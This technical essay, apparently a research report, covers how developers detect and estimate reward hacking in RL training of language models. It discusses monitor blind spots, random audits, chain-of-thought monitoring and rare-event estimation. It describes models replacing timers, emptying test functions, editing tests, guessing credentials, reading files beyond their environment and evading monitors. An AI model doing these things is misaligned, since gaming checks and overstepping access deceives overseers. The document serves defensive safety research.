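Developers can put a second monitor between the first monitor and the reviewers. Suppose it forwards to the reviewers 90 per cent of the exploits and 5 per cent of the false alarms it receives. About 508 flags remain, eight of them exploits, and a team that can read 1,000 rollouts can read them all. This assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If both are language models that tend to flag the same harmless rollouts, more false alarms will reach the reviewers.

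### Exploits that the monitor does not recognise

As with human auditors, a monitor's average sensitivity can hide a blind spot. If the monitor independently has a 90 per cent chance of flagging each exploit, it has a one in ten billion chance of missing all ten in the run. But if it always recognises nine types of exploit and never recognises a tenth, and the policy is equally likely to discover any one of them, it has a one in ten chance of missing every occurrence.

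With ten times as many rollouts, the run would contain 100 exploits. If the monitor's errors were independent, the chance of missing them all would be even smaller. For the monitor with a blind spot, that chance would still be one in ten, and training would have rewarded ten times as many exploits. If the exploit fell in the blind spot, reviewers who read only flagged rollouts would never see it, even if the policy came to use it in every rollout.

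Some random audits are therefore worth keeping. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 rollouts and choose 200 of them at random. The other 800 audits, used on flagged rollouts, find 0.72 exploits on average, compared with 0.9 if all 1,000 were used that way. The random audits give reviewers a 95 per cent chance of seeing any exploit that appears in at least 1.5 per cent of rollouts, whether or not the monitor flags it. If a third of rollouts pass the weak check and reviewers sample only from those, they have the same chance of seeing an exploit that appears in at least 0.5 per cent of all rollouts.

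Random audits on this scale would still miss the exploit while it is rare, and they help only if human reviewers can recognise exploits that the monitor cannot. They mainly protect against an exploit spreading unnoticed, as happened in the unaudited LeetCode run.

### Measuring a monitor

To estimate *s* and φ, developers need rollouts for which they already know the right verdict. METR built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless. Most of the other reviewed transcripts come from runs in which METR had instructed the model to misbehave, usually by deliberately underperforming. Only 103 show unprompted reward hacking.

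METR asked several language models to score each transcript from 0 to 10. When it set the threshold so that 5 per cent of harmless transcripts raised an alarm, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacks. METR estimated that its staff could handle about that rate of false alarms during an evaluation, but a training run of ten million rollouts would produce 500,000 of them. A flagged rollout would be only about 17 times as likely to contain an exploit as one picked at random. If one rollout in a million contained an exploit, 1,000 flagged rollouts would contain an average of about 0.017 exploits.

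Raising the threshold reduces false alarms only if the scores distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. METR found that monitors rarely gave intermediate scores, although GPT-5 did better than the others. It concluded that monitors could improve a lot where reviewers can accept very few false alarms.

The dataset is also too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A monitor with that rate would raise about one false alarm on the 1,014 harmless transcripts, and a monitor that raised none could still have a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three. Another 8,229 transcripts are probably harmless, but METR did not review them and estimates that 6 per cent are mislabelled. That is about 490 transcripts, far more than the eight false alarms that a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce.

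Some of the missed exploits were obvious. In one task, an agent had to make a program run faster but instead replaced the clock, so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had improved the program without manipulating any timers.

The 87 per cent figure may also be too high for new exploits. METR found the reward hacks through unusual scores, searches for words such as "hack" and "cheating", and some automated classification. An exploit with an ordinary score and no such words would probably be missing from the dataset, so a monitor's failure to catch it would not lower the measured sensitivity.

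### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may detect an exploit that the final answer hides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. In its reasoning, the model guessed B because that seemed to be the usual answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, although it had done no such analysis. A monitor that checked only the final letter would accept the answer if the guess was right.

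According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning can be far more effective than those that read only its actions and outputs. While training one of its reasoning models, OpenAI had found that a monitor based on the less capable GPT-4o was very good at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks, and much better when it could see the reasoning.

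METR got a different result on MALT, where hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking. The result is uncertain because METR had few examples with visible reasoning. METR suggests that a reward hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code, while deliberate underperformance may show only in the reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because a hack can be in the code and still be hard to spot.

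A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of an earlier Anthropic assessment, points out that monitors miss any reasoning that never appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers use monitoring of written reasoning alongside other safety methods and consider how their decisions might make it less informative. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues write that changes in training methods, data or scale could all have that effect, and they propose a set of tests for tracking it.

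### Monitoring internal use at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding *trajectories* (records of agents' work) and escalated about 1,000 conversations. This monitoring covered deployment, in which employees used finished models for their own work. An exploit missed in deployment can do harm, but no training step rewards it.

The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. If each conversation counts as one trajectory, OpenAI escalated fewer than one in 10,000. Escalated false alarms must therefore also have made up less than 0.01 per cent of trajectories, a rate at least ten times lower than in the example with 10,000 false alarms. This is evidence that people can handle the alerts from a very large amount of agent work.

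The monitor's sensitivity is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every behaviour that employees reported on their own, and others. But employees are most likely to report conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory, which helps to the extent that they miss different things.

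Slightly less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local setups. That could still be tens of thousands of trajectories. They are not a random sample, so a behaviour specific to those setups would never be monitored.

OpenAI sends serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. In the earlier training run example, where each day of review delay allows another 10,000 exploits, a 30-minute delay would allow about 208.

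### Monitoring training at Anthropic

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic automatically screened 15 per cent of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Suppose it chose them at random and the screening had a sensitivity of 0.9, which Anthropic does not state. The monitor would then flag 13.5 per cent of all exploits, and an exploit that occurred ten times would have a 77 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. A monitor that reads only part of a run can therefore detect far rarer exploits than human auditors can, but a flag helps only if someone reads it.

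Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes from thousands of environments. The model condensed its own summaries in stages, and staff read the results along with some of the underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, or about one in 3,750 episodes, and a person checked their most notable claims.

This review found rare cases of edited or deleted tests, invented output, and attempts to satisfy the likely grading criteria instead of the task. Anthropic gives no rates for these behaviours. If the 400 transcripts were a random sample and none contained a particular exploit, up to 0.75 per cent of episodes, or 11,250, could still contain it. The summaries cover far more of the run, but a model condensing a long transcript could easily omit a single changed line of code.

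Most of these readers were Claude models reviewing another Claude model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The summariser and the full-transcript readers could therefore miss the same rare exploits. Random audits by humans, or monitors from another company, would test this better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in other environments that the model had not trained on. Anthropic audited every environment in this part of its training and removed the affected ones from future runs, but the behaviour had already been rewarded in the current run.

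Anthropic also writes that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access during security tests. The same was true of a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. These incidents show that a developer with extensive automated checks can miss behaviour that someone with a different method finds. They do not measure how sensitive the training monitors are, because they came from evaluations.

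### Penalties and screening

While humans review flags, the weak check continues to reward the exploit. A developer can instead let the monitor intervene directly. Wong and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in the LeetCode environment. A *penalty* removes the reward for passing the tests, so a flagged response gets only the half point for an ordinary failure. *Screening* drops flagged responses from the update, so they don't push the policy towards or away from the exploit.

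The first experiments used a perfect monitor that ran the real tests. After 200 steps, almost no responses were exploits with the penalty, compared with 79 per cent without intervention. With screening, 0.9 per cent were exploits, perhaps because correct solutions that also replaced the test function still earned full reward, so training did not discourage replacing it.

The other monitors were less accurate:

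- *A probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80 per cent accurate during training with the penalty. Exploits still did not take hold in any of the three penalty runs, but they did in one of the screening runs.
- *A language-model judge*, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50 per cent accurate during training. However, it caught 85 to 95 per cent of the exploits, and its many false alarms caused most of the errors. The penalty still gave protection, while exploits took hold in two of the three screening runs.
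- *The real tests with deliberate errors*, set to be 90 per cent accurate, let exploits take hold in one of three penalty runs.

The last result follows from the rewards. In the failed run, the monitor missed about one exploit in ten, so the average exploit earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary failure earned 0.5, so the exploit was still the better choice on hard problems, as the threshold for human audits predicts. Wong and colleagues suggest lowering the reward for a flagged exploit to −0.5, which would reduce the average reward for an exploit to −0.1. By the threshold formula, the monitor would then have to catch more than 75 per cent of exploits. They did not test this change, and they expected a heavier penalty to harm honest responses more when the monitor flags them by mistake.

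Screening also failed in some runs when the monitor came to flag more than half of all responses. The few that remained then had a large influence on each update, and the exploits among them spread quickly.

False alarms also slowed learning of the real task. The judge, which raised many, reduced the model's final programming performance under both methods. At equal accuracy, performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher under screening than under the penalty. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag only one honest response in 1,000, which is probably harmless if the errors are random. But if it always flagged a particular honest way of writing code, training would discourage that style.

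These results provide little evidence about new exploits. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on responses from models that had already learned to exploit test functions, so its training data included the relevant type of exploit. Each setting had three runs, and in most runs exploits either stayed near zero or spread to between 40 and 60 per cent of responses, so one different outcome could change a comparison considerably.

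### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Rewarding a policy for passing a monitor can make the monitor less accurate, because training also favours exploits that the monitor misses. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during the runs in which exploits took hold, but there were too few of these runs to establish the cause.

OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and to use them only for monitoring. This leaves it free to respond to a flag by repairing the environment. However, while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, it accidentally let the automated graders that help set the reward take the reasoning into account. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating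 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with this analysis.

Anthropic has made similar errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one that exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

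Monitors may also become less sensitive as models become more capable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all of the company's earlier models, and in some tests was better at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. To calculate the gain from a monitor, a developer would therefore need to measure its sensitivity again for each new model.

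## Estimating exploit rates too low to sample

Random audits cannot measure the rate of an exploit that never appears in the audited responses, and a monitor can flag an exploit only after the policy has used it. However, developers with access to the policy can calculate the probability that it will write any given response, including one it has never written. *Importance sampling* uses these probabilities and examples from another model to estimate how often the policy produces a behaviour. *Extreme-value extrapolation* measures the probability of a behaviour on a modest number of tasks and predicts how high it will be on the riskiest in a much larger set.

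### Sampling from a different distribution

In importance sampling, developers draw responses from a *proposal*, a distribution in which the exploit is common, and then correct for the difference. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response *y*, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let E(y) be 1 if the response is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The exploit rate is

p = Σ π(y) · E(y) = Σ q(y) · [π(y)/q(y)] · E(y)

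The second sum is an average over responses from the proposal, so developers can estimate it by applying the strong check to *m* of them:

p̂ = (1/m) · Σ [π(y_i)/q(y_i)] · E(y_i)

The ratio in square brackets is the *importance weight*. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every exploit that the policy can.

For example, suppose the policy can exploit the LeetCode environment in two ways, with a total rate of one in a million. The table compares two proposals, each of which produces an exploit half the time. (The figures are original calculations.)

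| Exploit | Policy's rate | Proposal A's rate | Weight under A | Proposal B's rate | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty `run_tests()` | 0.8 in a million | 40% | 0.000002 | 0.01% | 0.008 |
| `run_tests()` that only prints | 0.2 in a million | 10% | 0.000002 | 49.99% | 0.0000004 |

With proposal A, 1,000 responses contain about 500 exploits, and the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 3 per cent of the estimate. Auditors would have to read a billion of the policy's own rollouts to measure the rate as precisely.

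Proposal B almost never produces the policy's preferred exploit, the empty function. In 90 per cent of samples of 1,000, the empty function does not appear, and the estimate is about 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other samples it appears once, and its huge weight raises the estimate to about eight in a million. The estimates average out to the true rate over many samples, but nearly every one is far from it. The low estimates also look reliable, because each comes from about 500 exploits with identical weights.

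Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If *r* is the share of the proposal's responses that are exploits, the variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

(1/m) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The first term shrinks as exploits become more common under the proposal. The χ² in the second term measures how much the proposal's mix of exploits differs from the policy's. It is 0 for proposal A and about 3,200 for proposal B, so B would need 6.4 million responses to match A's precision.

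### Finding a good proposal

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the rates of events that would almost never appear in a small sample. They estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the target, gave the best estimates.

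Wu and Hilton's other approach needs no example of the event. It fits a distribution to the model's internal scores for each possible output, then extrapolates from it to estimate the probability of the rare event. This also beat random sampling. They remain interested in it because importance sampling will probably fail when its search finds no examples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model gives harmful answers. The proposal distribution is the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. The estimates matched those from random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison used 10,000 random responses per request, so it cannot confirm the method's accuracy for rates far below one in 10,000.

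Yang and colleagues estimated much lower rates by fine-tuning a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. They mainly tested this on appearances of a given word or word piece, because they could calculate the true rates independently. For events in GPT-2 Small with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95 per cent of estimates from 128 responses fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate, on average. Fine-tuning each copy took another 38,400 responses. Even including that training, the method used over 800 times less compute than random sampling for events this rare. But it used about 146 times more compute than random sampling for a combination of three words that appeared in 0.66 per cent of responses.

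These results depend on short responses. Yang and colleagues tested lengths of up to 50 tokens. The importance weight of a response is the product, over its tokens, of the ratio between the policy's and the proposal's probabilities. If those probabilities differ by 1 per cent at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens and about 10⁶⁰ over 14,000.

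### Reasoning prefixes

The research group EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacking. It generated coding problems that cover 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a weak check with one deliberate flaw and a secure check without that flaw. For example, one weak check skips every test if the code contains a certain string. Each prompt included enough of a hint to find the flaw.

EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model, on some kinds of exploit and followed its use of others at eight checkpoints. The estimates at each checkpoint came from a method called *reasoning interpolation*:

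1. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the *donor*, on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason about the test problems before it answers. Its reasoning now tends to lead towards exploits, but it still resembles the original model's, because the fine-tuning included no reasoning.
3. Give the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study and let it continue.
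4. Run both checks on the result, and weight each exploit by how likely the model was to begin with those words, relative to the donor.

The weight depends only on the opening words, or *prefix*, because the model under study writes the rest itself, so the probability of the rest is the same in both distributions and cancels. This avoids a product over thousands of tokens, but prefix length still matters. At the first checkpoint, five-word prefixes led to exploits 4.1 per cent of the time and 100-word prefixes 18.6 per cent. By average log-probability, the model would begin with such a five-word prefix about once in seven million responses, and with such a 100-word prefix about once in 10⁶³.

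EleutherAI measured the true rates by sampling the model without prefixes, up to 64 times per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million responses | Measured exploits per million responses | Estimate divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 | 0.18 |
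| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 | 1.8 |

The early estimates are far too low. The estimate at checkpoint 1 implies 0.0003 exploits in a run of 102,400 rollouts, while the measured rate implies about 30. This undermines EleutherAI's hope that a low enough estimate could show that a run was very unlikely to produce reward hacking. Three of the late estimates exceed one million exploits per million responses, which is impossible for a true rate but can happen in an estimate when a few large weights dominate the average.

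The cause was the same as with proposal B. The donor's reasoning contained a plan to exploit from the start, but the reasoning behind most of the model's own early exploits did not. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent of the exploits followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits seemed to be accidental results of ordinary reasoning. By checkpoint 44, the share without such words had fallen to 16.7 per cent, and the estimates were much closer.

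The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 per cent. With the later of two cutoffs, every kind that exceeded 10 per cent had a steeper slope than every kind that did not. Predictions made with prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were little better than chance. However, there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not exceed 10 per cent came from models that had not trained on exploits. Distinguishing those models from one trained to exploit is much easier than predicting the course of a single run.

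Four kinds of exploit come closest to a test of early warning, because none of them appeared in random samples before checkpoint 25. Their combined estimated rate was about two in a trillion at checkpoint 1, 74 in a million at checkpoint 6 and 0.09 in a million at checkpoint 15. At checkpoint 25, it was 810 in a million, close to the measured 990. The estimate rose before the exploits appeared, but it also fell by a factor of about 800 between checkpoints 6 and 15, so a single estimate would have been an unreliable warning. The match at checkpoint 25 is based on about four observed exploits. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning throughout and has not tested the method in reinforcement learning.

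### Extending the tail

An accurate estimate for one task may be a poor guide to the rate for another. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful request in 25 ways, the most effective version raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700. Most of the risk may come from a few unusual inputs that a small test set does not contain.

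Jones and colleagues try to predict how risky those inputs will be. They worked with queries to a finished model, but the same steps could apply to training tasks:

1. Draw *m* queries at random and measure the *elicitation probability* of each, the chance *p* that a response to it shows the behaviour. This can be positive even if no sampled response does.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with *p* and spreads out very small values.
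3. Take the ten highest scores. The *i*-th highest is exceeded by roughly a share i/(m + 1) of all queries.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. To predict the riskiest of *n* queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and the probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of S falls linearly as the score rises, so −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

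In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 coding tasks has an exploit probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) per attempt, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in tasks shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If two more tenfold increases each shrink it by another third, it reaches about −1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 tasks should have an exploit probability of about 1.7 per cent. A developer could therefore expect exploits on some tasks without having seen any.

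Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some predictions must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its predictions were too low 72 per cent of the time.

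They also predicted the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 responses would show the behaviour. Their predictions from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Overall, their predictions extended up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A run of ten million rollouts with 1,000 audits would require extrapolating four orders of magnitude, although the relevant count for this method is the number of different tasks, which grows much more slowly than the number of rollouts.

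Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate exactly in a single pass. An exploit can take many forms, so estimating its probability requires repeated sampling. When Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query. For 1,000 coding tasks, that would mean at least 100,000 strong checks, which is practical only if a program performs them. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the sampling needed and found that their predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated to only 2.3 times as many queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using estimates from another rare-event method in the same kind of forecast.

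### A rare kind of task

The straight line can also be wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The prediction was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Part of the error comes from noise in the choice of test queries, part from curvature in the true tail, and part from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test set. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent navigates small grid layouts, about 0.15 per cent of which contain many traps. On average, a test set of 96 layouts contains 0.15 of these trap-heavy layouts, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary layouts, and the line fitted to them carries no information about the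 traps.

The earlier example of one environment in 10,000 with a loophole presents the same problem. If honest tasks have low exploit probabilities that follow a smooth curve, extending the curve does not reveal a task whose test function the policy can replace. To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst cases follow the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. But this training requires scores from a large and varied set of tasks, and they acknowledge that it could make the score a worse measure of safety.

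Another method avoids extrapolation by reaching the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the worst responses in a first sample, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat with a higher threshold. The probability of the final event is the product of the stages' probabilities. If each stage keeps one in ten, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. The method requires only prompts and responses. It produced estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

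The method needs a measure of how close a response came to the event. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, which vary by degree, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a response came to defining its own `run_tests()`. Their probabilities are also for artificial prompts, so they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Known exploits and unknown ones

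For an exploit that developers can describe, these methods could in principle close much of the gap between the exploration and checking budgets. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of events so rare that 1,000 random audits of a run of ten million rollouts would almost surely miss them, and of even rarer events, usually to within about a factor of ten. So far, though, the methods have been this accurate only for simple events in small models. The one attempt on actual coding exploits was off by up to a factor of 100,000.

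The rate of an exploit that nobody has thought of is much harder to estimate. Developers can define the event as broadly as "passes the weak check and fails the strong one", but importance sampling also needs a proposal that makes the exploit common, and EleutherAI built its donor from known examples. With extrapolation, an unknown exploit raises a task's score only if it appears in the sampled responses, and an ordinary audit of those responses would also have found it. After a clean random sample, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the rate of any exploit that auditors would recognise, even if they hadn't anticipated it.

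Both kinds of estimate also describe the policy at only one moment. In the LeetCode environment, for example, a rate measured before training would have been far too low by step 80. Developers would therefore have to repeat the estimates during training, and the importance weights become less stable as the policy moves away from an old proposal distribution.

If developers know an exploit well enough to build a donor, they can often repair the weak check instead of estimating how soon the policy will find the flaw. Estimates are more useful for exploits that are hard to block, such as programs that memorise a fixed set of tests, or for deciding which of many environments to repair first. They might also give some warning of unknown exploits if the rates of different exploits rise together. The kinds of exploit that EleutherAI tracked were not among those it trained on, and the model still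 learned most of them. But all the exploits relied on flaws in how short programs were checked, so the result is weak evidence about other types of exploit.
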